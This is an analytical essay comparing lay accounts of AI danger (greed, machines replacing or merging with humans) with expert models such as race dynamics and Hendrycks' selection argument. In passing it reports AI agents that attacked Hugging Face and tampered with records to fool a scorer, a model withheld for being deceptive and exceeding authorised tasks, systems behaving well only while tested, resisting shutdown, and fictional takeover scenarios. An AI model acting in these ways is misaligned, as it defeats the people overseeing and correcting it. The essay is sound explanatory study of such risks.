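Vicki Felmlee's *AI will finish the job we programmed it to do. Destroy humanity* (2026), a Substack essay, begins with people digitising the world's books and newspapers to protect them from fire, disaster and, above all, war. Technology companies then looked at the archive and wondered "How can we make money?" They had AI read it all and tried to sell the results. Felmlee writes that the AI found more about war than about any other subject, "by something like 500 billion to one", and so concluded that humans want war.

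In Felmlee's account, greed explains why companies trained AI on the archive, but the harm comes from what the archive contains. By her reasoning, a charity that trained an AI on the same books to help schoolchildren would have built the same machine. Her theory is closest to misalignment, since the system learns the wrong goal in training and nobody asks it for a war.

Felmlee is right that developers train language models on huge collections of human writing. Her ratio can't be literal, because a single gardening book would then imply 500 billion works about war. The more serious problem is that training a model to predict text about battles makes it able to write about them, but something further would have to make it start one. Felmlee also offers no remedy, and she expects people to destroy humanity eventually even if they stop AI from doing so.

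*Driven to Extinction* is a self-published book by an author who uses several pseudonyms. He signed the essays that grew into it as A. Nobody. He offered the book as a free PDF under the name funnyfranco (2025), describing himself as "uncredentialled, unknown" and without an academic background. The paperback followed in August 2025 under the name Axiom (2025).

In his first chapter, he blames capitalism but says outright that bad actors are not the cause, which is unusual for a story about greed. He argues that companies that spend time and money on safety lose to companies that don't, and that governments face the same problem with their rivals. Somebody therefore builds a superintelligence without adequate safeguards. It protects itself from being switched off, because it can't complete any task once it is off. It escapes human control, and humanity probably dies out.

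So at least one lay writer with no credentials, A. Nobody, explains the danger through incentives, in much the same terms as researchers who study AI races. He differs from them mostly in how certain he is. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, the chance of disaster varies, whereas he thinks the race is almost certain to end in extinction whatever anyone does. Like Felmlee, he therefore has no remedy to offer.

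The op-eds and blog posts focus more on blaming people. Johnstone (2026), in *The Real Danger Of AI*, writes that the biggest threat is "the same oligarchs and empire managers as usual" and mocks the idea of a superintelligence that wipes out humanity in "mechanical vengeance". Few experts expect AI to act out of vengeance either. In the misalignment model, having a goal that people get in the way of is enough to make a system dangerous.

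Her main example is a CNN report about the US military. An AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran, and American planes were apparently already in the air before people noticed the mistake. The incident is alarming, but greed and malice don't seem to help explain it. Johnstone can fairly blame people for choosing to use AI for military intelligence, but the error came from an unreliable system and could have misled a peace-loving general just as easily.

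Cook (2026), in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, blames the super-rich, for whom he says AI is a new tool in the pursuit of power and profit. But he also grants that a superintelligence would have goals "we cannot begin to fathom" and would probably care about us as much as we care about ants. He believes in both dangers, which would not show up in a survey that made him choose between them. He ranks the billionaires first, partly because they are already doing damage. The Common Dreams op-ed similarly calls for better AI safety, monitoring and independent oversight, and also for confronting corporate power.

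### A second greed story

Some critics blame greed, saying that AI companies profit from talk of danger. Paris Marx, a technology critic and podcast host, argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of escaping AI agents attract press coverage and impress investors, while the greater threat is the environmental damage the companies do. The news site Zeteo ran the essay as a reply to one by the AI researcher Nate Soares. Cory Doctorow makes a related complaint in a 2026 book. According to Brandi Field's review, *Human cost of AI bubble outweighs tech's potential* (2026), he objects to the story companies tell investors and bosses, in which AI replaces workers, cuts costs and keeps the companies growing forever.

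Lay writers who blame greed accuse companies either of hiding or ignoring a real danger because safety is expensive, or of exaggerating a danger because fear is good for business. A company could do both, for instance by exaggerating what its product might do in ten years while neglecting what it does now. But a reader who believes both accusations without specifying when each applies can use them to explain anything a company does.

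### A journalist's version

Lovely wrote *Obsolete* (OR Books and Nation Books, 2026), which covers the same subject, after hundreds of conversations with AI researchers, campaigners and people in the industry. He is a journalist, so his explanation still counts as lay under the definition used here. In the subtitle, he calls AI development a "Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Us".

In Lovely's account, a small group of people with enormous financial backing want machines that produce labour, which would free the owners of capital from depending on workers. But he also says the problem has several layers. Someone has to get AI systems to do what people want, and people have to want the right things. Companies have to compete, and will do only as much safety work as helps them compete. Governments point to foreign rivals as a reason to hurry. Replacing the people in charge would deal with some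 of this at most. Lovely wants to stop the project altogether through public pressure, and cites the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s as a precedent.

In an endorsement on the book's own website, the broadcaster Krystal Ball writes of "the richest men on Earth" and "the oligarchs' dystopian plots". This turns the book's argument about competition into one about villains, and some people will see only the endorsement.

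The table places four of the texts on the grid used for the expert models.

| Part | Felmlee | *Driven to Extinction* | Johnstone | Lovely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | AI, after companies train it | Companies and governments, then AI | Oligarchs and "empire managers" | AI companies and their backers |
| Motive or goal | Companies want money; AI gives humans the war they seem to want | To avoid losing; AI protects itself | Power, through war and abuse | Profit, and labour without workers |
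| Capability | To read everything and act on it | Superintelligence | Today's unreliable systems are enough | To do nearly all human work |
| Steps | Digitisation, training, wrong lesson, then a gap | Race, weak safeguards, escape | Military adoption, errors and misuse | Race, replacement of workers, loss of control |
| Outcome | Humanity destroyed | Extinction | War and "the same evils" | Mass unemployment, inequality, possibly worse |
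| Remedy | None | None | Taking AI out of their hands (implied) | Public pressure to stop the project |

### Motives and incentives

A motive is what a person wants, whereas an incentive is what a situation rewards. A shopkeeper who waters down his milk because he enjoys cheating people has a bad motive. If he does it because every other shop does and his customers buy the cheapest milk, he faces a bad incentive. Sacking him solves the problem in the first case, but in the second his replacement will soon be watering down the milk too.

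The greed story is usually about motives, so it fits some of the expert models it resembles (misuse, concentration of power and competition) better than others. It differs from misuse because an executive who sells an unsafe product for money is reckless but doesn't set out to hurt anyone. Johnstone's warmongers fit misuse better, since they want the technology partly to kill people. The greed story fits concentration of power better still, because one person's ambition is part of the mechanism. It looks most like the competition model on the surface but differs from it the most, because the race can continue when nobody in it is greedy.

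Pharyngula's *The real danger of AI* (2026), a post on a biology blog, blames the people who run AI companies, not the software. On that view, most of the danger from a leading AI company should disappear if a new executive takes over who has no interest in money or status and wants only for AI to go well.

The danger of a coup does shrink while she is in charge, because she won't use the company's systems to seize power. But her successor or a thief still could.

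The risk of misuse changes less. She can spend more on safeguards and refuse to release a model that helps people build weapons, but she doesn't control the criminals or the other companies they can turn to. The risk of gradual disempowerment hardly changes, because the people replacing workers with AI are her customers, and they can buy elsewhere if she refuses to sell to them.

Misalignment would also mostly remain a problem under better leaders. AI systems can learn to convince their evaluators instead of getting answers right, even if nobody involved is greedy. A benevolent executive can pay for more testing and wait longer for the results, which might help a great deal, but she can't fix the problem if her researchers don't know how.

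Suppose she is racing in the earlier example from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, with a lead of 0.3 over a runner-up that considers losing as bad as a disaster. She begins at full safety, so the runner-up can overtake her with a safety level just under 0.7. She wants the winner to be as safe as possible, and her system would be safer than the runner-up's, so she lowers her safety slightly to get back in front. The runner-up then lowers its safety again. This continues until the runner-up's safety level is zero and hers is 0.3, with a 70% chance of disaster.

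The well-meaning company leader had a good reason to cut safety at every step, since a win for her was safer than a win for her rival. But she ended up where two ruthless companies would have, because how badly the runner-up wanted to win limited how much safety she could keep.

In this model, she could do better by committing to full safety and accepting defeat. The runner-up could then win with a safety level just below 0.7, and the chance of disaster would be about 30%. She would have to watch a less careful company build the technology and resist the thought that she could do it more safely.

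If both companies get benevolent executives who trust each other, the race ends and both can be fully careful. So the greed story is right that better people would solve the problem, but only if they ran every company near the front and trusted one another. Two kind executives would still race if each believed the other would ruin the world.

### The delays of autumn 2026

If greed drives AI companies, we would expect them to give up money or time for safety only when forced to or when it pays. Two events that autumn tested this prediction.

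In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model did not meet company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

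On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

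The OpenAI case fits poorly with a crude greed explanation, in which companies never put safety before speed. A subtler version can explain it fairly easily. Businesses don't want to buy software that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so a greedy company would have had reason to hold the model back, just as a cautious one would. The case therefore can't show whether the motive was greed or concern for safety.

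Anthropic's decisions, especially the pause on releases, are a better test of whether the company puts safety ahead of its own interests. A company that holds back a finished model gives up sales, and filters against misuse mainly protect people other than the paying customer. But a reputation for caution is valuable to a company that sells to banks and governments, so it would take a longer pause, with customers leaving for a rival, to show that safety came first.

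These delays are also some evidence against the second greed story. If talk of danger were only marketing, we would expect companies to warn of danger without holding back models they could sell. Marx could reply that calling a model too dangerous to release is the best advertisement. But if both releasing and withholding a model show greed, nothing a company does could count against the theory.

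The six-week delay may have done little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of its length. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research in the meantime and its decision did not bind any other company.

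The estimate is weak evidence about Amodei's motives either way, and it doesn't prove that the delay was for show. It measures the delay's effect on the world, whereas the greed story is about what the company was willing to give up. A sincere and expensive sacrifice by one company could still gain the world only a few days if its rivals carried on. The estimate is therefore better evidence for the incentive account, in which a single well-meaning company can't do much alone.

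### The best reply for the greed story

Someone who blames greed can answer that people created these incentives when they founded the companies, raised the money, promised investors a return and decided to compete. An executive who says that the race leaves her no choice may have helped to start it. Motives also affect who gets the job, because investors looking for fast growth are unlikely to pick someone who would rather wait. The industry might therefore never appoint the benevolent executive in the test.

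Greed can also influence people without their noticing. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational programme at the University of Texas, points to the riches and glory that draw people into AI development and to self-serving bias, the tendency to reason towards conclusions that benefit us. Someone who stands to make a fortune from AI has a motive to believe that the risks are exaggerated or that the race is unavoidable, and may believe it sincerely.

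This helps explain a puzzle that A. Nobody raises in another essay. The ultra-wealthy can often protect themselves from disasters, but he argues that no bunker would save them from a hostile superintelligence. Greed should then make billionaires cautious, since their money would be useless to them if humanity went extinct. Either they don't believe in the danger, which self-serving bias could explain, or they think someone else will build the system anyway, which competition could explain.

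The strongest part of the reply is A. Nobody's collection of cases in which companies pursued profit at terrible cost to other people. Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, Union Carbide had cut the plant's construction budget from $28 million to $20 million. Purdue Pharma promoted the opioid OxyContin as having a low risk of addiction despite evidence to the contrary. He chose these cases because they were among the worst, so they can't show how often companies behave this way. He accepts that not every company is unscrupulous, but argues that with superintelligence a single reckless one would be enough.

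A little arithmetic shows why that could matter. If ten developers each have a 5% chance of being reckless, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them is reckless is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The figures of ten and 5% are invented, and a reckless developer would also need to be near the front of the field and fail in the worst possible way. Still, the calculation illustrates how bad motives can matter, which the incentive account can leave out. Most executives may be decent people under pressure, but the danger could come from one who isn't.

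Whether greed or competition drives AI developers also matters for policy. Binding safety rules for every developer would restrain the greedy and relieve the pressure on everyone else, so people who disagree about motives can support them together. They may disagree about breaking up the largest AI companies. A breakup would reduce the owners' power, which many writers who blame greed want. But it could also replace one company that has a large lead with several that are closely matched, and in the race model a smaller lead leaves less room for safety.

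## Lay writing in which machines replace humans or merge with them

Other lay writers care less about who builds AI than about what the machines become. In the replacement story, machines replace humans as the dominant species or make them unnecessary, which could happen even if every AI company had well-intentioned owners. In the merger story, humans merge with machines and either survive that way or cease to be human.

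### From a New Zealand sheep farm to Amazon

The idea that machines will replace humans is older than the computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer and later a novelist. Writing as "Cellarius", Butler wondered what would be "man's next successor in the supremacy of the earth". He applied the ideas of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery, tracing every machine back to the lever as if to a common ancestor. He thought watches might one day drive clocks to extinction, and that humans would become "the inferior race" as machines became able to regulate themselves. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea, counts at least three authors who wrote about evolving, self-reproducing machines in the twenty years after 1860.

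Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, as people treat "the horse and the dog", because they would need people to fuel, repair and reproduce them. He still called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, the machines had already won. The letter is partly a joke, and a footnote describes the bump under the bowl of his tobacco pipe as a vestigial organ. But Butler saw a real weakness in his own reassurance: it would no longer hold once machines could reproduce without help.

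Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", has a bloodier ending. Its artificial workers rebel and wipe out humanity.

Recent books often keep Butler's evolutionary framing. Wood (2023), in *On the Origin of Artificial Species*, borrows Darwin's title and treats AI as the product of "artificial selection". Wood, who runs a small IT consulting company, says the wrong choice about AI will lead to our extinction and the right one will take us to the stars. Solomon (2025), in *100 Years to Extinction*, extends the line from monkey to ape to human with a genetically engineered superspecies and then robots. He imagines robots a million years from now marvelling that animals created their civilisation.

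Some writers find the prospect of machines replacing humans consoling. Zwicker (2025), in *AI: Humanity's Ultimate Last Child*, proposes that our last act as a species should be to build an AI heir and send it into space with a record of our existence.

The story is also familiar enough for writers to mock. *Want perspective & maybe wisdom re: AI?* (Brin, 2026) includes the cover copy for the novelist David Brin's non-fiction book *ailien minds*. In that copy, "doomers" cry that vast cyber-minds will crush humanity or make it irrelevant. Brin accuses the people building AI of clinging to clichés from history and bad science fiction, and recommends studying how evolution and earlier technological revolutions went.

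### How the machines win

In most versions of the story, AI is a new species, the more capable species wins, and the winner either removes or keeps the loser.

The word "species" is a metaphor for now, since companies decide which AI systems to build and copy. The claim that the more capable species wins usually rests on what humans have done to other animals. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich mention the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, the gorilla problem. Gorillas now depend on their more intelligent relatives, humans, for survival, and humans could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way.

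The gorilla analogy is good evidence that a species can lose control of its fate to another that means it no harm, but weaker evidence that this will happen to us. Humans evolved to want land and food that gorillas also need, and nobody has to build an AI system that wants such things. Lay writers often skip this point. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Intelligence Explosion*, the filmmaker James Barrat says that a superintelligence will probably take steps to destroy humanity, but the review gives no reason why it would. Researchers usually cite instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system may seek resources because they help with almost any goal.

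In *The Second Intelligent Species*, the machines mostly take people's jobs. Its author, Marshall Brain, came from computing and gave the book away on his website. The subtitle says humans will become "as irrelevant as cockroaches", and the chapters attribute this mainly to job losses. In his account, self-driving trucks put a million drivers out of work, and computer vision then does the same to tens of millions of people in shops, restaurants and construction. Wealth becomes concentrated. People without work live either on a "perpetual vacation" or in "welfare dormitories", depending on what society decides, and Brain recommends a basic income. He then discusses conscious computers and robot morality, and ends by explaining why we have never met any aliens.

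Brain's scenario resembles gradual disempowerment up to the dormitories, and he describes more of the steps than most lay writers do. Basic income would deal with the poverty, but people who live on a payment from a government that no longer needs their work or taxes might have trouble defending that payment. On the expert model, they would need political power as well as money.

### Two novelists explain their machines

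In *Please Don't Let the AI Read This*, Safahi (2026) draws on his own novel to answer a question he says sensible people keep asking him: how could a computer with no hands kill anybody? In the novel, a superintelligence called Hexelon runs a paradise. People have already given it hands, because it operates the factories, power grids, water plants and hospitals, as well as the repair robots in every substation. One man replaces the line of code that makes Hexelon wait for human approval with "proceed", and by morning the robots have cut the power across a continent.

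The machine then attacks three times. First, it releases a plague over the cities that it thinks would take too many resources to hold. Next, tiny machines enter transformers, water filters and hospital generators during routine maintenance and cause faults that each look like ordinary wear. Finally, nearly a thousand specks of self-copying machinery activate in the oceans and double every 15 minutes.

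The beginning is the most believable part. Bengio and colleagues also consider an AI system's access and permissions central to any loss of control, and neither requires a body. An approval step is realistic too, since the software around an AI agent can make it ask a person before it acts, and a person can remove that check. But removing it only lets the agent do what it was already inclined to do. In a system built on a language model, those inclinations come from training and are spread across the model's weights, so no single line of code could make a safe system murderous. Hexelon must already have been dangerous, and Safahi says little about how it became so, except that it treats people as variables in a problem.

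The ocean machines are the least believable part, and a reader can reject them and still worry about the substations. If nothing limited their growth, a thousand specks that doubled 96 times a day would outweigh the oceans within a day, even if each weighed only a millionth of a gram. But they would run short of energy and materials long before that, and nobody has built anything like them.

In Brendan Nugent's novel *The Sentient Ones*, set in Britain in 2070, AI has rescued humanity from the worst of climate change and now rules it with lifelong solitary confinement and punitive amputations. In an interview for Cliftop Publishing's *AI and the price of salvation* (2026), Nugent calls this the alignment problem and insists that the novel "is not a story about evil machines". The term fits, because the novel depicts goal misspecification. The AI pursues a stable climate, which people wanted,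 without the limits they would have set if they had thought to.

Nugent also blames the AI's lack of empathy, which is a separate matter. A thermostat has no empathy, but it does no harm because its goal is narrow and it can do very little. An AI with strong empathy for future generations might still cut off some people's hands to protect those generations.

### Does natural selection favour AIs?

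One expert, Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, argues for something close to Butler's theory in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The paper starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires DNA: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more copies than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions, and that competition between companies and between armies will select among them.

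Hendrycks gives the example of two agents, one told never to break the law and the other told not to get caught. The second has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. Agents that deceive people, gain influence and avoid being switched off will spread for similar reasons. He calls these traits selfish, but he doesn't mean that the agents have feelings about themselves. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his argument, counts an AI that puts people out of work as behaving selfishly even if it doesn't know what a human is.

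An invented example shows how fast this could go. Suppose 1% of agents are rule-breakers, and companies make 5% more copies of them per generation than of law-abiding agents. The ratio of rule-breakers to the rest grows by a factor of 1.05 each time, and they become half of all agents after

ln 99 ÷ ln 1.05 ≈ 94 generations.

With one generation a year, that would take most of a century. If agents copied and modified themselves every hour, it would take four days. Hendrycks stresses this difference because AI generations could be far shorter than human ones.

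If people find and withdraw a tenth of the rule-breakers in every generation, the factor becomes 1.05 × 0.9, or 0.945, and the rule-breakers die out. Catching just under 5% each generation would be enough to stop their share from growing.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a similar objection. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people decide which dogs have puppies. AI systems are so far domesticated in this sense, since people decide which ones to release and will try to weed out any that seem deceitful or power-seeking. Developers also redesign systems in large leaps and borrow ideas from one another, which makes the process less like Darwinian evolution. Butler had similarly written in 1863 that usefulness to humans did for machines what natural selection did for animals.

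Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army might want lethal AI. They agree with Hendrycks that it would be a grave danger for AIs to "go feral", copying themselves without human control and competing for resources. They disagree with him mainly about whether ordinary market competition would produce such traits while people still do the selecting.

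Hendrycks could reply that rule-breaking agents will learn to hide from the people trying to weed them out. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent needs a selfish motive before it has any reason to hide one, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair criticism of the evolutionary argument, but it offers limited reassurance. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tampered with records to fool a scorer, and ordinary training seems to have been enough to produce that behavior. Boudry and Friederich explicitly set such cases aside because they aren't Darwinian. If they are right, "AI is a new species" explains the danger poorly, though the danger may exist for other reasons.

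Hendrycks and the lay writers make similar main claims but propose different remedies. Butler wanted to destroy the machines, while Hendrycks wants developers to design agents' motivations carefully and constrain their actions, and wants institutions that reward cooperation. Hendrycks wrote the paper for a wide audience, so some lay writers may have taken their evolutionary language from him, although Butler came up with the idea without help from an AI researcher.

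### Joining the machines

One response to the prospect of machines overtaking us is to become partly machine. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that humans will merge with AI, and Elon Musk has promoted his company Neuralink's brain implants partly as a way to keep up with it. Both have made the idea popular, though neither is a lay writer, since Kurzweil has built AI systems and Musk runs a company that builds them.

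In his 1993 book *Metaman*, the writer Gregory Stock describes humans and machines merging into a single planetary superorganism. Mindplex's *Generation AI and the common future of biology and technology*, a review of his new book, reports that he expects the change to begin with children born after 2022, who will grow up among AI companions, and eventually to alter our sense of self "profoundly and permanently".

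Gregg Braden, who writes about science and spirituality, sees merging with machines as the catastrophe. The publisher's description of his book *Pure Human* warns that we may be "the last generation of pure humans" and that within a generation we could "devolve" into a hybrid of synthetic bodies, AI and computer chips, less able to think, love and adapt. He presents humans as having their own "innate human technology", which machines threaten to supplant. Of these texts, this is the closest to a religious account, in which people as they are have something precious that they could lose without anyone dying.

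Stock and Braden expect much the same event, but they disagree about whether the beings that result would still be us, and whether that matters. More information about brain implants might correct Braden's timetable but wouldn't settle this disagreement.

Americans seem closer to Braden. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a summary of polling by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, reports that in 2023, 71% of respondents supported a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans and 72% a ban on robot-human hybrids. A smaller majority, 59%, opposed uploading human minds to computers. "AI-enhanced" could mean anything from a smart hearing aid to a second brain, so respondents may have had different things in mind. Results also vary with the sample. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) put the institute's questions to two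 groups of Americans in late 2024. Support for a ban on sentient AI was 66% in the more representative group and 57% in the other, whose members had more experience with AI.

### Four hopes and four fears

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, offer an explanation of why the same future can attract Stock and horrify Braden. They surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

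- People hope that AI will let them live much longer (immortality), and fear losing their identity in the process (inhumanity).
- They hope for a life without work (ease), and fear becoming redundant (obsolescence).
- They hope that AI will satisfy their desires (gratification), and fear that humans will stop needing one another (alienation).
- They hope for power over others (dominance), and fear that the AI will turn on them (uprising).

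Control links each hope about intelligent machines to a corresponding fear. In a lecture description, Dihal argues that the human-like qualities machines would need to fulfil our hopes would also leave them free not to fulfil them. This fits many stories better than it fits current AI, since a system can be very useful in one job without being able to choose another.

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal tested the scheme on 1,078 people in a weighted, nationally representative online survey in the UK. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the percentages may well have changed. The 85% of respondents who had heard of AI read eight statements in random order, without being told which were hopes and which were fears. They rated their feelings about each from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). In the table, "concerned" means a score of 1 to 3, "excited" means 8 to 10, and "likely" means 8 to 10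 on a similar scale.

| Theme | The statement, in brief | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | AI medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | Enhancement makes us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Ease | Computers do more of our daily tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | We rely too much on machines, which replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
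| Gratification | AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Alienation | We prefer AI's company to people's | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Dominance | Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

The replacement story was much better known than the merger story. About half of respondents had heard that machines might make people unnecessary, and 44% that computers might become more powerful than us, but only 13% had heard that we might become more machine than human. Only 12% thought this last idea was likely, but 38% found it concerning, so people don't seem to need much exposure to the merger story to dislike it.

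Two of the supposed hopes, dominance and gratification, worried more people than they excited. Cave and colleagues suggest that respondents saw the fear behind the hope, which supports pairing each hope with a fear. A simpler explanation for dominance is that many people dislike weapons. The hope and fear in each pair were about equally well known, except that noticeably more people had heard of the uprising than of smarter weapons.

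The uprising statement is about computers becoming more powerful than us and doesn't mention an uprising. Someone could agree that this is likely while thinking of chess, so the 30% who did were not necessarily expecting a revolt. Cave and colleagues meant obsolescence to be about work and alienation to be about relationships, but they acknowledge that, by an oversight, the obsolescence statement covered both. The 51% who were concerned about it may have been worried about their jobs, their relationships or both.

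### Does a dangerous AI need feelings?

Lay writers who dismiss the danger often assume that a machine would have to hate us to be dangerous. The City AM op-ed *Malevolent superintelligence?* calls Nick Bostrom's scenarios absurd and says he expects intelligent machines to be hostile. But its example is Bostrom's paperclip-making machine, which uses up the world's resources, including what people are made of and live on, without any hostility toward them.

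Others assume that an AI must become conscious before it becomes a threat or a rival. In his book, Brain asks what will happen when "the first sentient, conscious computer" appears. *Cyberspecies* (2025), an Apple Books listing for a novel about sentient AIs, calls self-consciousness "the next logical step in AI development". The novel's author, Scott Frazer, has a doctorate in chemistry, according to the press release *Scott R. Frazer's New Book, "Cyberspecies"* (2026).

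Safahi correctly treats consciousness as unnecessary for an AI to be dangerous. When Hexelon decides that humans are the problem, it "felt nothing about this, because it had nothing to feel with". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains the expert view by separating consciousness from situational awareness, which is a system's ability to report facts about itself, recognise its circumstances and adjust what it does. A system that can tell when people are testing it can deceive them by behaving well during the test and differently afterwards, whether or not it is conscious.

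Consciousness may still be relevant, though. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that AI would be safer if its makers could prove that it was not conscious. A system that knew it had no experiences would have less reason to act for its own sake, and might wonder why being shut down should matter. If it instead believed it was conscious, it might decide that its own welfare outweighed everyone else's. If its makers had trained it to maximise total welfare, it could follow their instructions and still conclude that killing humans was right.

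The second point identifies a real additional danger. The first helps less than it seems to, because instrumental convergence also applies to systems without feelings. The paper accepts that alignment problems and misuse would remain.

Beliefs about AI consciousness could also matter, whether or not they are right. Hendrycks suggests that some AIs may take on human traits that appeal to our compassion, and that governments might then grant them a right not to be deactivated. In the more representative of Pauketat and colleagues' two samples, 17% believed that sentient AI already existed and another 38% were unsure.

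### Can't we just unplug it?

Today people can usually shut down a dangerous AI system, as they did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But most of the experts in Field's survey did not agree that people always can, and Safahi's novel illustrates one reason for doubt. His characters cut the network worldwide within about two minutes, and the machines attack anyway because Hexelon had given them orders in advance.

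This reasoning is correct but incomplete. Shutting down a central computer doesn't stop programs that are already running elsewhere. The largest AI models need a lot of specialised hardware, so a repair robot could not hold a full copy of one, but it could hold a list of instructions. However, Hexelon needed months of preparation, which nobody noticed because nobody read the factory logs in time. The off switch failed because people used it too late, so monitoring is at least as important as the switch.

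Hendrycks describes a less dramatic problem. AI systems could become so entangled with power grids, finance and people's private lives that turning them off would do serious damage. Suppose that shutting down the system that runs a country's electricity would kill 1,000 people, and an official thinks there is a 1% chance that the system is about to kill 50,000. The expected loss from leaving it on is 0.01 × 50,000, or 500 lives, so a sensible official leaves it on. If the country had kept a backup that reduced the deaths from a shutdown to 100, the official would switch the system off. These figures are invented, but they show why an official might not use a working off switch, and why it helps to keep a way of managing without the AI.

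Butler made a cruder version of this argument when he said that if people could not bring themselves to destroy their machines, they were already slaves. His conclusion is too strong, since most people who can't do without a water pump are not enslaved by it. Dependence becomes dangerous when the thing we depend on also acts on its own goals, or when someone else controls it.

### Would merging keep humans in control?

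The hopeful merger story assumes that joining with AI would leave the human part in charge. Speed is one difficulty. Imagine a ten-hour job in which a person has to spend one hour making judgements, while AI does the other nine hours' work a hundred times faster. The merged worker finishes in

1 + 9 ÷ 100 = 1.09 hours.

A rival who lets AI do the whole job equally well finishes in 0.1 hours, about eleven times as fast. A brain implant could save the time people spend reading and typing, but not the time they spend thinking. If companies compete on speed, they have a reason to drop the human part, much as Hendrycks expects them to drop human oversight of ordinary AI. Customers could demand a human part or laws could require it, as they might for a judge or a surgeon, and then the slower worker would keep the job.

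Kurzweil's followers could answer that enhancement will eventually speed up the thinking itself. But if the artificial part does nearly all the thinking, it also makes nearly all the decisions, and it is hard to say in what sense the human is in control. Then even people who don't hold Braden's spiritual views have some reason to share his worry about ceasing to be human.

Merging with an AI doesn't improve its goals. Someone who merged with a misaligned system would give it access to their brain. Even if the system did exactly what its maker wanted, the wearer would have to trust the company that sends the updates. Merging might help some people keep pace with machines, but only if developers had already made the AI safe and the wearer, not the company, had the final say over it.

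## Patterns across thousands of letters, forum posts and news articles

Braden's book can't show whether millions of people share his fear of a last generation of "pure humans" or hardly anyone does. To find out what large numbers of people write about AI, researchers have collected letters to governments, newspaper articles and social media posts. They sort them mostly with software because there are too many for anyone to read.

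### How software sorts text into topics

A topic model is a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear together. In letters about AI, "artist", "copyright" and "stolen" might form one group, and "jobs", "wages" and "layoffs" another. Researchers don't give the program a list of subjects. They usually decide how many groups it should find, then read the results and name each group.

In the best-known version, latent Dirichlet allocation, each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and each document is a mixture of topics. To get the expected share of a word in a document, multiply each topic's share of the document by the word's share of that topic, and add up the results. Suppose a letter is 70% about copyright and 30% about jobs, and "artist" makes up 4% of the words in the copyright topic and 1% in the jobs topic. Then we expect "artist" to make up

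0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 1% = 3.1%

of the letter. The program works backwards from the words in thousands of letters to the topics and mixtures that would best account for them.

A topic model that ignores word order can't distinguish "Billionaires will use AI to replace workers" from "AI will use workers to replace billionaires", though only the first is a story about greed. It may also assign a letter that ridicules the idea of extinction to the same topic as one that predicts it. Topic models can show what people write about, but they don't capture how people think one thing leads to another, which is an essential part of a folk theory.

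### Ten thousand letters about the AI Action Plan

In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to draw up an AI Action Plan, and in February the government asked the public for suggestions. NITRD, a federal office, said the plan would set out how to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and spare companies unnecessary rules. It published 10,068 responses after removing duplicates and off-topic letters.

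*What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the think tank Institute for Progress, counts 9,313 letters from individuals, about 93% of the total. About 40% of these writers were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym. More than 90% of these letters were extremely short, negative and, in the institute's judgement, without substance. About 95% concerned copyright, and many of those dealt with its effect on artists.

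Letters purely about extinction must have been rare, because only about 470 individuals left copyright out. Someone who had read only books about killer superintelligences would not have expected this. Many of the copyright letters may have told a story about greed, in which companies take artists' work to make money. But that story is about theft happening now, and a count of subjects doesn't measure how many people told it.

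IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from 721 letters by organisations, including 605 about gathering evidence of AI's risks. Some of these 605 were requests for threat models, along with plans for what the government would do as the evidence changed. The leading AI developers tended to avoid discussing evidence of risks and wrote more about infrastructure and deregulation.

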